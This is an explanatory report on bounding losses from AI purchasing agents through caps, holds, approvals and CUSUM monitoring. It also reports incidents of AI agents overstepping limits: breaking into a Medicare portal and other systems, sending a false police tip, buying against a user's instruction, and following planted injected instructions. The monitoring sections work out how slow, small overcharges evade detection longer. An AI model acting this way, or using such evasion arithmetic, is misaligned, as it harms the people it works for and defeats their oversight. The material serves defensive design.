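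The reimbursement rule began in the same month as the power to delay payments, so a simple comparison of losses before and after would mix their effects. The two measures may also reinforce each other, because a bank that has to refund victims has more reason to stop a suspicious payment. Singapore's banks combined cooling-off periods with alerts and other measures, so the effect of the cooling-off periods is also hard to isolate.

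### The cost to honest payers

A UK bank that delays a payment must tell the customer how to unblock it and must compensate them for any interest or late fees, according to FStech's *UK Banks to be given extra time to investigate fraud*. This doesn't cover every harm a delay can cause, such as a tenant losing a flat because the deposit arrived three days late.

Holding only suspicious payments delays far fewer honest ones. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is a scam, and a bank's screening flags 80% of scams and 0.1% of honest payments. Out of a million payments, the bank holds 80 of the 100 scams and about 1,000 honest payments, or roughly 12 honest payments for every scam. If it held every payment, it would delay almost 10,000 honest ones for each scam. But the 20 scams that looked most like normal payments go through without any delay.

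Each bad purchase in slow misconduct looks normal, so an operator that wants protection against it can't rely on suspicion in this way and would have to hold every payment. A three-day hold is a minor nuisance for a company buying office supplies, but if detection takes 60 days on average, catching 95% of bad payments requires a 180-day hold. If the company spends $1,000 a day, its suppliers would be waiting for about $180,000 at any time. If they borrow at 5%, that costs them $9,000 a year, and they would probably raise their prices to cover it or refuse the business.

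A hold also has to come before the harm. If the supplier ships paper as soon as it receives the order, the company can withhold the payment but still has a delivery to return. Some actions, such as deleting files, may be impossible to undo.

### Approval fatigue

In Wang's wallet design for AI agents, any payment that fails an automatic check, such as the daily limit, needs the owner's approval. Wang says the design doesn't solve approval fatigue, where an owner who receives too many requests may start approving them without reading them carefully. In the paper's example, an attacker triggers 50 requests in 30 minutes, which leaves the owner 36 seconds for each.

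A high volume of approval requests can wear people down even without an attacker. Wang's target is to block or escalate no more than 5% of legitimate requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments, one of them bad, and the checks escalate the bad one and 5% of the rest. The owner receives about 51 requests, of which 50 are legitimate. Someone who approves them all without looking is right 98% of the time and has little reason to start checking.

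Wang doesn't measure how quickly people's judgement declines, and the planned evaluation assumes that the owner responds optimally. Wang notes that if the owner approves everything, only the automatic blocks provide protection. But Wang's algorithm, as specified, never refuses a payment outright. It sends every payment that fails a check to the owner, so an owner who approves everything would override the caps too. Approving one payment above the daily limit is also easier than raising the limit, because the payment needs only an ordinary confirmation, while the increase requires a fingerprint or face scan.

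The simplest remedy is a second, higher limit that no routine approval can override. The purchasing agent might spend up to $1,000 a day alone and up to $2,000 with approval, and the system would refuse anything beyond that. Even if the owner approved every request, r would be $2,000 a day, so the operator should use that figure in a worst-case calculation.

An operator can also limit how many approvals an agent may request. If the limit is ten a day, the owner has time to read them, and an unusual number of requests serves as a warning. Some legitimate purchases will have to wait, however. In Wang's design, a request expires after 30 minutes by default, and the payment does not go ahead. This is safe, but a compromised agent could still flood the queue until legitimate requests expire unread.

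Wang suggests grouping requests and adjusting the thresholds to fit the owner's past decisions. Grouping could help, particularly if the owner sees the total for each supplier. Adjusting the thresholds is riskier, because if a tired owner approved everything, the system would request approval less often.

Reviewing only new or unusual payments also reduces the load. Wang's policies can require approval for an agent's first payment, but once any payment under a policy succeeds, the check no longer applies to later ones under that policy. An agent could therefore buy pens from a known supplier and then pay a stranger without triggering the check. The design's optional list of permitted recipients would catch this if the owner looks closely at each request to add a name.

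### A second AI model as the approver

An AI model could review every payment without tiring, and 36 seconds would be ample time. Whether it counts as an independent approver depends on what it shares with the agent.

A second approver that is a copy of the agent's model shares almost all of the agent's faults. If the agent misreads a pack size, the copy is likely to misread it too, much as the three people at Citibank misunderstood the same software. If training left the agent with a harmful goal, the copy probably has that goal as well. A model from a different developer is less likely to have the same faults, although models trained on similar text may still make some of the same mistakes.

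The two models may also rely on the same information. If both read a web page that contains a planted instruction, the attacker can try to manipulate both at once. The approver should work from the order, the contract and the delivery records, taken from the company's own systems rather than the agent's summary. Asking the agent to explain a suspicious purchase would repeat the New York Fed's mistake of sending its questions to computers that the thieves controlled.

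Separate credentials matter just as much, because an approving model adds no protection if the agent can reach its login and approve the payment itself. Wang's design avoids this by accepting only approvals signed by the owner's device. It doesn't let an agent approve another agent's payments, even those of its own sub-agents.

An agent could also reword a refused request and send it again, much as the hackers in the Bangladesh Bank case corrected and resent their rejected orders. Suppose the approving model refuses a bad payment 95% of the time and judges each version independently. The chance that at least one of 50 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If the system freezes the agent after three refusals, the chance falls to about 14%.

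A second model can make misconduct much less likely to succeed, especially if that model comes from another developer and works from separate records. But it doesn't lower the worst case. To count on a lower figure, the operator would need to know that the two models never fail on the same payment. A good record on past payments can't establish that, particularly if one of the models is deliberately behaving well for the time being. It is safer to calculate the worst case on the assumption that the second model approves everything.

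Slow misconduct is hard for any approver, human or AI, to detect when they see one order at a time. If the purchasing agent diverts $50 a day through inflated orders, each order can match its invoice exactly. The approver could more easily catch this by comparing how much paper the company bought over a year with how much it used. Many companies also skip approval for payments below a set amount because the review can cost more than the payment is worth, so an agent that stays below that amount needs no approval.

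## How much can slow misconduct take before anyone notices?

People also steal from their employers in small amounts that look ordinary, and fraud investigators have recorded how long these thefts go undetected. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey of members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases of fraud by people against the organisations they worked for. Members investigated these cases, from 143 countries and territories, between January 2024 and September 2025.

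### How long employee fraud lasts

The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection, and the median loss to the employer was $104,000. ACFE puts the typical loss at $9,400 a month. The table shows that losses rose with duration. Its last column divides each median loss by the midpoint of the duration range.

| Duration | Share of cases | Median loss | Approximate loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|
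| Up to 6 months | 33% | $40,000 | $11,000 |
| 7–12 months | 23% | $100,000 | $11,000 |
| 13–18 months | 9% | $150,000 | $10,000 |
| 19–24 months | 13% | $168,000 | $8,000 |
| 25–36 months | 9% | $250,000 | $8,000 |
| 37–48 months | 4% | $429,000 | $10,000 |
| 49–60 months | 4% | $800,000 | $15,000 |
| Over 60 months | 5% | $1,115,000 | – |

The monthly loss varies less than twofold while the duration varies more than tenfold, so the total depends mostly on time. This fits the assumption behind the r × D term in the inequality. But each row describes different frauds, so the table doesn't show how any one fraud develops.

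Some slow frauds last a long time. Employees who made false or inflated expense claims took $1,900 a month and typically continued for 18 months. Slowness alone doesn't explain this, because employees who stole cash their employer kept on hand took a similar amount, $2,200 a month, but lasted only nine months.

The thief's position seems to matter more. Ordinary employees stole $6,300 a month and went unnoticed for eight months, while owners and executives stole $20,700 a month and went unnoticed for 23 months. Executives can often override checks and discourage questions, which may explain why they steal faster yet take longer to catch.

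Frauds with one perpetrator cost $4,600 a month, those with two cost $10,400, and those with three or more cost $27,000. The median duration was 12 months in every group, so larger groups don't appear to have been caught sooner, even though any member could talk or make a mistake.

Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. More than half of the tips came from employees, and about a third came from customers and suppliers. Automated monitoring of transactions uncovered only 3% of the frauds. Those had lasted seven months, compared with 12 for frauds uncovered by tips and 24 for those the police reported to the employer. Monitoring may look faster than it is if it mainly catches the frauds that are easiest to spot.

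An operator can't count on as many tips about an AI agent as about an employee. Investigators noticed at least one behavioural warning sign in 84% of perpetrators, most often that the person was living beyond their means. An agent has no lifestyle to observe, and it may work without colleagues who see what it does. Suppliers and customers can still complain. A computer can also log every action an agent takes, which few employers could do with their staff, but the log helps only if someone examines it.

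Of the victim organisations in the survey, 56% recovered none of the money they lost and 15% recovered all of it. This supports setting R, the amount recovered, to zero in a worst-case calculation.

### Frauds that nobody found

ACFE counted a case only if the investigation was complete and the investigator was reasonably sure who had committed the fraud. The data therefore exclude undiscovered frauds, so the typical duration of all frauds must be longer than 12 months.

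How much longer the true median is depends on the share of frauds that are never discovered, which nobody knows. Suppose 60 of every 100 frauds are eventually discovered and the other 40 never are. The median for all 100 is then the duration that the shortest 50 stay within. Those 50 make up 83% of the discovered frauds, and in ACFE's data the 83rd percentile falls between 25 and 36 months, so the true median would be two to three years. If more than half of all frauds were never discovered, there would be no median duration.

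The survey also asked each investigator to describe only the largest case they had worked on. Someone who had investigated one $500,000 fraud and five small expense frauds would have reported only the first. This probably raises the typical loss it reports, and leaves the survey with the least data on small, slow frauds, which most resemble slow misconduct by an AI agent.

### Delays in AI incidents

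Three disclosures from 2026 give some idea of how long AI developers take to notice misbehaviour by their own agents. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, falsely indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip went to spam and never reached detectives. Anthropic took more than two months to discover it, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the event.

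On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the government agency responsible, on 10 September, and the agency's staff first saw the email the next day. OpenAI therefore took at most 54 days to detect the breach and at least another 29 to report it.

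Only the first of these periods counts towards D, because a developer can stop an agent as soon as it knows about the problem. The second matters to the victim, because the agency could not start repairing its portal until it heard about the weakness, and other people might have used it in the meantime.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a longer delay. During tests of their hacking skills, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations, the earliest in April. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and by the next day had found all three break-ins, which involved six of the runs.

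Roughly three months passed before anyone began the search, which took two days. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins either. Automatic security systems at PyPI, a public library of code, stopped one part of the harm sooner. They removed a malicious software package about an hour after a model uploaded it, but 15 computers had already run it.

| Incident | First harmful action | Developer detected it | Developer told the victim |
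|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip | 18 July | More than two months later | 7 October |
| Medicare breach | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Break-ins during tests | April | 24 July | 27 July |

The Medicare delay of up to 54 days is close to the 60 days in the purchasing agent example, while ACFE's median of 12 months is about six times as long. The AI incidents may give too hopeful a picture, because they also include only misbehaviour that somebody detected and disclosed. Anthropic also found no evidence that the models in its tests were pursuing goals of their own, and an agent that tried to hide its actions could take longer to catch.

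Delays could also become shorter. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. D would be close to zero for behaviour that the classifier detects.

### Adding up small discrepancies

A classifier of this kind detects misconduct only when a single action looks wrong. In slow misconduct each action looks ordinary, so a monitor has to combine evidence from many actions. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) test is a standard statistical method for doing this, and it can be used to calculate how much an agent can take before the alarm goes off.

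Suppose the company knows what each item should cost. On honest orders, the price differs from the expected one by a random amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation s of $20. Then the purchasing agent starts adding d dollars to the price of every order. Nobody can prove this from a single invoice, because differences of $20 are normal, but the average difference has moved from zero to d.

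Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, describe the general form of the test. The monitor keeps a running score and updates it after each observation, with a correction that makes the score tend to fall under normal conditions. Here the best correction is half of the overcharge that the company wants to detect. If x is the latest difference between the actual and the expected price, then

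new score = max(0, old score + x − d/2).

While the agent is honest, the score falls by an average of d/2 per purchase, but the zero in the formula stops it from going negative, so the agent can't build up credit that would hide later overcharges. Once the agent adds d to every order, the score rises by an average of d/2 per purchase, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

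A low threshold catches the agent sooner, but it also produces more false alarms, since a run of expensive but honest purchases can push the score up. Such runs become exponentially rarer as the threshold rises. To keep false alarms at least G purchases apart on average, a threshold of (s²/d) × ln(G) is enough, where ln is the natural logarithm. Dividing the threshold by the climb of d/2 per purchase gives the delay:

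purchases before the alarm ≈ 2s² ln(G) / d².

The agent takes d dollars on each of those purchases, so

loss before the alarm ≈ 2s² ln(G) / d.

The overcharge d is in the denominator, which means that a smaller overcharge leads to a larger total loss. These are the results if s is $20, G is one million and the agent makes ten purchases a day:

| Overcharge per purchase | Purchases before the alarm | Time before the alarm | Loss before the alarm |
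|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 28 | 3 days | $550 |
| $5 | 442 | 6 weeks | $2,200 |
| $1 | 11,000 | 3 years | $11,000 |
| $0.50 | 44,000 | 12 years | $22,000 |

Halving the overcharge quadruples the delay and doubles the loss. Monitoring still helps a lot. This test would detect the agent that diverts $50 a day, or $5 on each of ten purchases, after about 44 days and $2,200, long before it reached $60,000.

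For small overcharges, the formula sets the threshold higher than necessary, which makes false alarms much rarer than one in a million purchases. A company could lower the threshold until false alarms came about that often. By a more precise approximation, it would then lose about $4,900 to the $1 overcharge and $7,600 to the 50-cent one. The loss still rises as the overcharge shrinks, but more slowly than under the formula's threshold.

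The company also has to choose d before it knows what the agent is doing. A test set up for $20 overcharges barely reacts to $1 ones, so the company would need to run several tests side by side and accept more false alarms in total.

### The cost of false alarms

If one purchase in a million sets off a false alarm, a single agent that makes ten purchases a day would cause one every 274 years, but a company with 1,000 such agents would have one every 100 days.

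Tolerating more false alarms doesn't shorten the delay much. If the company accepts one false alarm in every 10,000 purchases, a hundred times as many as before, ln(G) falls by a third. The loss from a $1 overcharge drops from $11,000 to about $7,400, but the company with 1,000 agents now has a false alarm every day.

Better price information helps much more, because the loss depends on the square of s. If the company compares each invoice with the supplier's current price list and so reduces the standard deviation from $20 to $10, the loss from a $1 overcharge falls by three-quarters, to about $2,800, with no extra false alarms.

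Ghafouri and colleagues treat the choice of threshold as a problem of minimising total cost. They add the cost of investigating false alarms to the damage that an attack does before the alarm. Their attacker knows the threshold, starts at the most damaging moment and continues until the alarm. For the purchasing agent, suppose that each investigation costs $200 and the agent overcharges by $1 at some point during 10,000 purchases. The total is then

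200 × 10,000 / G + 800 × ln(G).

The total cost is lowest, at about $7,100, when there is one false alarm per 2,500 purchases. It rises to about $11,050 at one per million, nearly all of it from theft, and to about $23,700 at one per 100, mostly from investigations.

This calculation assumes that the agent is certain to misbehave. If the chance of misconduct is only 1%, the best setting is one false alarm per 250,000 purchases, and the company would accept a longer delay in detecting misconduct. A company therefore needs to estimate the chance of misconduct before it can set its monitor well.

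The best threshold also changes with the amount at stake. In simulations of a water-distribution network, where an attack does more damage when demand is high, Ghafouri and colleagues found that a threshold that varied over time left the defender with smaller losses than a fixed one. A company could likewise make its monitor more sensitive in weeks when an agent handles unusually large orders.

### What a review of past purchases can miss

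Some companies will look back over a batch of purchases and check whether the total is too high, instead of testing continuously. Random differences partly cancel out in a large batch, so the standard deviation of the total over n honest purchases, known as its standard error, is s√n rather than s × n. For 10,000 purchases it is $20 × 100 = $2,000.

Suppose the company investigates if the total is more than two standard errors, or $4,000, above what it expected. An honest agent would exceed that threshold by chance in about 2% of reviews. An agent that had taken $4,000 altogether would have an even chance of escaping notice. If the only control were a $200 cap on each transaction, the agent could take $2 million over the same purchases.

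| Purchases in the review | Total that reaches two standard errors | Average per purchase | Allowed by a $200 cap alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $400 | $4.00 | $20,000 |
| 10,000 | $4,000 | $0.40 | $2 million |
| 1,000,000 | $40,000 | $0.04 | $200 million |

The amount an agent can take without standing out grows with the square root of the number of purchases, so to take twice as much, it has to spread the amount over four times as many purchases. Under the cap alone, the possible loss doubles whenever the number of purchases doubles.

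A review like this puts no upper limit on the total an agent can hide. It can also miss larger thefts. An agent that had taken $8,000 over 10,000 purchases would still escape detection about 2% of the time, when random differences happened to fall in its favour. An operator can use these figures to judge a typical loss, but not to guarantee a maximum one.

### When the assumptions fail

Both calculations assume that the company knows the correct price, that the random differences are independent, and that the harm appears in the amount the company measures. They also assume that the differences follow a bell curve, but real purchase data often contain a few very large values, which would cause extra false alarms.

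A company rarely knows the correct price exactly. If it estimates the normal price from 400 past purchases, the estimate has a standard error of $20/√400 = $1. The company then can't tell a $1 overcharge from an error in its baseline. Ordinary inflation causes a similar problem, because a 1% price rise adds $1 to a $100 order. And if the company learns what is normal from the agent's own purchases, any misconduct present from the beginning becomes part of the baseline. Price lists or other buyers' invoices are a safer basis for comparison.

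Independence matters because the square-root rule relies on random differences cancelling out. Prices tend to rise and fall together, so the differences may not cancel. If the correlation between any two purchases is ρ, the standard error of the total becomes

s × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)).

With a correlation of only 0.01, the standard error for 10,000 purchases rises from $2,000 to about $20,000, and the amount that can stay hidden rises from $4,000 to about $40,000. Beyond that point, the hidden amount grows almost in proportion to the number of purchases, so the advantage of a large batch disappears. The company can avoid much of this increase by comparing each price with the market price on the same day.

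The test can't detect harm that doesn't change the measured amount. An agent that pays exactly the right price for paper nobody needs leaves d at zero, and the misconduct could continue indefinitely unless a complaint or a scheduled audit exposed it. The false police tip involved no payment. To detect harms like these, the company would have to measure something other than price.

### Stealthier attacks that did less damage

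A small overcharge can take more in total than a large one because the delay before detection grows faster than the overcharge shrinks, but this is not true of every system. Laszka, Abbas and colleagues (2018), in *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks*, simulated attackers who tampered with the traffic lights at a four-way intersection. Sensors on each road counted traffic in 15-second intervals, and the detector learned the normal pattern from a month of simulated counts. It raised an alarm when new readings became too unlikely under that pattern.

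Laszka and colleagues found that an attack that changed 4.4% of a traffic signal schedule took about an hour to detect, with a negligible rate of false alarms. They then compared attacks ranging from slight to drastic, using a detector setting that had produced no false alarms in a month of normal traffic. They measured total damage by counting the vehicles that failed to get through the intersection before the alarm. Slighter attacks could last longer before they were detected, but they always did less total damage.

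The delay must therefore have grown more slowly than the damage per hour fell, probably because the detector measured something other than the damage. A small change to the signals immediately affects the timing of traffic, even if nearly all the vehicles still get through. But in the purchasing example, the stolen money is both the damage and the only evidence of it, so an agent that takes less leaves less to detect.

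Laszka and colleagues' result suggests that a company should look for signs of misconduct that stand out even when little money is missing, such as an invoice from a supplier that has never delivered anything. But they tested only one detector on one simulated intersection, so stealth may still help an attacker elsewhere. The frequency of checks also matters. In *Lie Rarely, Lie Big*, Anand and Pappas (2026) found that the damage a compromised robot could do unnoticed within a team depended on how often its teammates checked its reports.

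### Where caps help and where monitoring helps

Monitoring does little to stop a single very large payment. If the purchasing agent sent $50,000 to a fraudster, the CUSUM test would raise an alarm at once, but the money would already be gone unless a hold delayed it. A $200 transaction cap prevents the payment. If the agent instead took the full $200 on each purchase, a test set up for $20 overcharges would normally raise the alarm on the second purchase, after a loss of $400.

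The cap has no effect on an agent that adds $1 to each order, and lowering it from $200 to $100 would not change that. The lower cap would halve the most the agent could take in one purchase, but it would also block some honest orders. Better price data could cut the loss from the $1 overcharges by three-quarters, but it would not stop the $50,000 payment.

An operator can also rely more on a cap than on monitoring. A properly enforced cap holds whatever the agent does, whereas the loss under monitoring is an average that depends on accurate prices, records the agent can't alter, and someone acting on the alarm. Only experiments can establish how often monitors catch bad payments by real agents. If the monitor fails, only the daily limit restricts the losses, which can continue until somebody notices by other means. The typical employee fraud in ACFE's survey went unnoticed for a year.

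## How well do spending limits on AI agents work today?

A limit works only if the agent can't ignore it. The payment system enforces some limits on today's agents by refusing any payment that breaks them. Others depend on the agent provider's software, and some are only instructions to the AI model.

### Signed mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that Google created, relies on mandates, digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of an agent buying a $199 pair of trainers. The user approves an open mandate on a screen that no AI model controls, allowing the agent to spend up to $200 on these shoes at one shop within the next hour. The agent fills a basket, signs a closed mandate for that exact purchase, and submits both mandates. The shop checks that the basket matches what the user allowed,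 and the credential provider, which supplies the card details, checks the amount and the recipient.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires these checks to run in ordinary deterministic code, not in a language model. It describes preventing prompt injection as infeasible, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. A manipulated agent can still choose bad shoes, but the checks will reject a $300 pair if the limit is $200.

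The most an agent can spend in total depends on which other conditions the mandate contains. With a cap of $200 on each purchase, the possibilities include:

| Conditions in the mandate | The most the agent can spend |
|---|---|
| One purchase | $200 |
| One purchase a month, at most 12 in all | $2,400 |
| One purchase a month, no maximum number | $200 a month until the mandate expires |
| Purchases at any time, $1,000 budget | $1,000 |
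| Purchases at any time, no maximum number or budget | No limit until the mandate expires |

The budget, the maximum number of purchases and the expiry date are all optional, so a valid mandate can lack a total bound.

The $200 in the first row also depends on nobody accepting the same mandate twice. A manipulated agent could try to use one open mandate to approve ten orders worth $2,000 in total. AP2 forbids this, but the rule applies only to the agent's side. Credential providers, card networks and payment processors may reject the duplicates, but they don't have to. AP2 suggests that the agent's provider put the signing key behind deterministic code that checks each closed mandate before signing it. If that code is correct, the model can't exceed the limit.

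To enforce a budget, someone has to add up the earlier purchases. If a mandate allowed cards from two credential providers, neither would see the total unless they shared their records. Mistakes over units could also undermine a limit. AP2 defines the cap on a purchase in cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50, which looks like dollars. Software that read a cap of 20,000 cents as $20,000 would allow 100 times the intended amount.

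### Cards tied to one agent

Visa gives each agent its own card credentials and authorises each payment as it happens, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. The user sets spending caps, restricts the agent to certain merchants, and chooses when a purchase needs approval. Because the agent doesn't authorise its own payments, the network can refuse a payment above the cap whatever the model tries to do. Stripe's and Mercury's cards for agents work on the same principle.

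Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that Visa also handles chargebacks and refunds under its agreement with OpenAI. These could raise R, the amount recovered, but only for purchases that the cardholder notices and successfully disputes.

Mastercard's Agent Pay could let an assistant buy tickets within a set budget, and its Agent Pay for Machines lets programs pay one another within defined parameters, as Umoh reports in *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?* Mastercard's Verifiable Intent lets the parties check a transaction's details for fraud or in a dispute, and Mastercard says it shares only the minimum information necessary. This evidence helps settle who should pay for a loss but doesn't limit its size.

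The card industry is still working towards a common standard for payments by AI agents. EMVCo, which maintains the chip-card rules, published a draft framework and asked for comments by 30 September 2026.

### Prepaid wallets

Agents also make very small payments for data and computing services, often through a protocol called x402. A server answers the agent's request with a price, the agent pays in cryptocurrency, and the server delivers the result.

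Fireblocks, a company that holds cryptocurrency for businesses, provides software for AI agents and warns that "the agent enforces no spending limit of its own." The agent never holds the keys that authorise payments, so it has to ask Fireblocks to sign each payment. Fireblocks can cap each payment and the hourly or daily total, restrict who can be paid, and require a person to approve large amounts. These limits hold even if an attacker takes over the agent's computer.

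An agent also can't spend more than its wallet holds. Fireblocks recommends keeping the balance small and topping it up on a schedule. If a company starts with $50 and restores the balance to $50 every week, a compromised agent can take $50 before the first top-up and $450 over 60 days. Regular refills turn the total bound into a rate bound. The payments are irreversible, so R is zero.

### What the payment system can't check

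OpenAI's dots rely on a different safeguard, the user's approval of every purchase through ChatGPT Wallet. Wagman (2026) argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that this safeguard won't and shouldn't last, because an agent that needs approval for every purchase only speeds up checkout. The safeguard also weakens if a tired user stops reading the requests.

Wagman gives the example of an agent that plans a family holiday on a $5,000 budget. It books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment is within the budget and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered. The budget limits the waste to $5,000, but it doesn't stop the agent from spending the money on a bad holiday.

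An instruction not to spend anything can also fail. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway, using an access token the user approved weeks earlier. The retailer accepts the order because the token is valid and the user's instruction never left the agent provider's systems.

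These are typical divisions between limits and instructions:

| Payment method | Limits that don't rely on the model | Instructions the model could ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 mandate | Price, items, shop and budget, if the mandate includes them | Any wish that the user didn't turn into a condition |
| Agent's own card | Spending cap, permitted merchants | Which product to buy from a permitted merchant |
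| Fireblocks wallet | Balance, caps, permitted recipients | Whether a service is worth its price |
| ChatGPT Wallet | The user's approval of each purchase | Preferences the user forgets to check |

The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the US standards agency to identify ways to verify that a user had delegated authority. According to Fortune, the bill wouldn't expressly require records that link the user's request, the agent's actions and the final charge across different companies.

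### The banks' warning

On 22 September 2026, a group of banks including NatWest, Bank of America and ING warned that shopping agents could increase scams, fraud and data breaches. They wrote that the technology was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections, in a report covered by The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). Customers were enthusiastic about agents but worried that one might overspend, and were unsure who would help them if it did.

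Two of the risks in the report could undermine spending limits. An agent might ask for a customer's ordinary card details and type them into a website. A cap on the agent's own card wouldn't apply to that payment, and the bank might see only a normal online purchase. An agent might also steer the customer towards a payment method with weaker protections, which would make it harder to get money back.

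The banks plan to propose that merchants and banks be told when an agent is involved in a transaction, that agents' decisions be more transparent, and that customers' data be better protected. Knowing when an agent is involved would at least let a bank set a separate limit on agents' purchases.

Banks also have their own money at stake. Fortune (2026) reported in June that they were worried about fraud claims over purchases by agents, which a customer could deny having authorised. In Mastercard's *The race for intent, consent*, a majority of financial institutions expect fraud to increase significantly as agents do more of the shopping. Only one consumer in ten would let an agent complete a purchase alone.

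Ed McLaughlin, Mastercard's president, addressed the same concern as the banks when he discussed rogue agents in October, though he wasn't answering them directly. He told Umoh that a payment company needs to know which agent is buying, who permitted it and what it may buy. He also wants to involve people again so that they can refuse a purchase, but that would do little against slow misconduct.

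Other responses concern who should pay. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney said at a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. Wagman suggests holding responsible whichever party can prevent the harm most cheaply. Either rule would give a provider that had to pay a reason to set tighter limits.

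### A guard between the agent and its wallet

In *Proof-Gated Signing*, Ghosh (2026) tested a system that combines a rule for each transaction with a budget for the whole session. It protects cryptocurrency wallets, where an agent can trade tokens as well as make payments. Ghosh assumes that the agent may propose any transaction.

Even an accurate check before signing a transaction isn't enough, because conditions on a blockchain can change before the transaction takes effect. Ghosh calls this state drift. For example, a token's owner can set its transfer fee to zero during the check and then raise it to 90%, so the recipient gets only a tenth of the payment.

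The guard deals with it in three steps:

1. It runs the proposed transaction on a private copy of the blockchain and records what would enter and leave the wallet.
2. A solver, a program that can prove or disprove inequalities, checks whether the result satisfies the owner's policy for every price within 0.5% of the current one.
3. The guard signs the transaction together with conditions, such as a minimum amount the wallet must receive. If any condition fails when the transaction runs, the wallet cancels all of it.

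The policy restricts unexplained loss: the value that leaves the wallet, minus the value that comes in, minus payments to approved recipients. With the settings in the experiment, a transaction must satisfy both

unexplained loss ≤ 3% of the value sent out + $25

and

unexplained loss so far this session + unexplained loss on this transaction ≤ $5,000.

Approved payments don't count towards the value sent out either. If the agent trades $10,000 of one token for $9,820 of another, the unexplained loss is $180, below the $325 that the first rule allows. But if it repeats the trade, the losses reach $4,860 after 27 trades, and the second rule blocks the 28th.

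### Results of the wallet experiment

Ghosh wrote 260 scenarios, 140 harmful and 120 benign, and ran them on a test blockchain with a wallet worth about $1.85 million. Harm meant that money reached an attacker or was destroyed, or that an attacker gained ownership of the wallet's vault. This definition didn't depend on the guard's policy, so the guard couldn't succeed merely by following its own rules.

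| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Benign scenarios passed | Total taken or destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 140 | 120 of 120 | $12.18 million |
| List of approved contracts and recipients | 100 | 100 | $558,000 |
| Simulation and policy check, without conditions | 81 | 117 | $855,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 131 | 117 | $42,000 |

The conditions account for most of the difference between the last two rows. The guard missed all 50 attacks that relied on state drift when it ran without the conditions, but none of those attacks made money when it ran with them.

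The three benign transactions the guard refused were trades of $100,000 to $117,000. They cost the wallet between 2.2% and 2.6%, within the 3% limit, but would have cost more than that limit at the worst permitted prices.

Ghosh also tried Anthropic's Claude as a reviewer on 120 of the scenarios. It prevented 58% of the attacks, compared with 93% for the guard on the same set. Showing Claude the simulation helped it recognise a fake exchange, but made it more likely to approve an attack in which the exchange's code changed after the check, because the simulation was run before the change and looked clean.

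These percentages describe attacks that Ghosh designed, on simplified contracts, so they don't predict how often the guard would succeed in real use. The division between what it guarantees, what it only bounds and what it doesn't cover is more useful:

| Protection | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed | The policy on tracked tokens, for all prices in the range; the amounts credited to approved recipients; checked spending allowances; ownership of the wallet's contracts |
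| Bounded | Losses small enough to pass the rule for each transaction; changes within the 1% tolerance on money coming in |
| Not covered | Assets the guard doesn't track; authorisations signed outside the blockchain; a mistaken policy or price source; an agent that holds the signing key itself |

Everything in the first row depends on the guard's code being correct. An independent audit of Ghosh's first draft found that the guard credited the amount the agent meant to pay, not the amount that arrived, so a malicious token could take part of a payment without the guard counting the loss. Ghosh fixed this by checking what the recipient received. In a test without that check, all ten attacks of this kind succeeded.

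The guard can also block honest users' transactions. In separate tests, two Claude models followed planted instructions to deposit money in a fake bridge, a service that claims to move tokens between blockchains, and the guard blocked the deposits. It would also block a deposit in a genuine bridge unless the owner had authorised it, because in both cases money leaves the wallet and nothing comes back immediately.

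### The slow drain and the session budget

All nine failures came from slow misconduct. In each, the attacker ran an exchange that paid 98.5% of the fair rate, and the agent traded there 20 to 30 times. Each trade lost about 1.8%, so none broke the 3% rule. In a tenth version, the first trade was bad enough for the guard to refuse it.

The session budget held the attacker's gain to between $4,530 and $4,760 in the nine cases, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 without any defence. The reduction was modest because the scripted attacks were short. An attacker who made 200 such trades would gain far more without a defence, but the budget would still limit the gain to about $5,000 per session.

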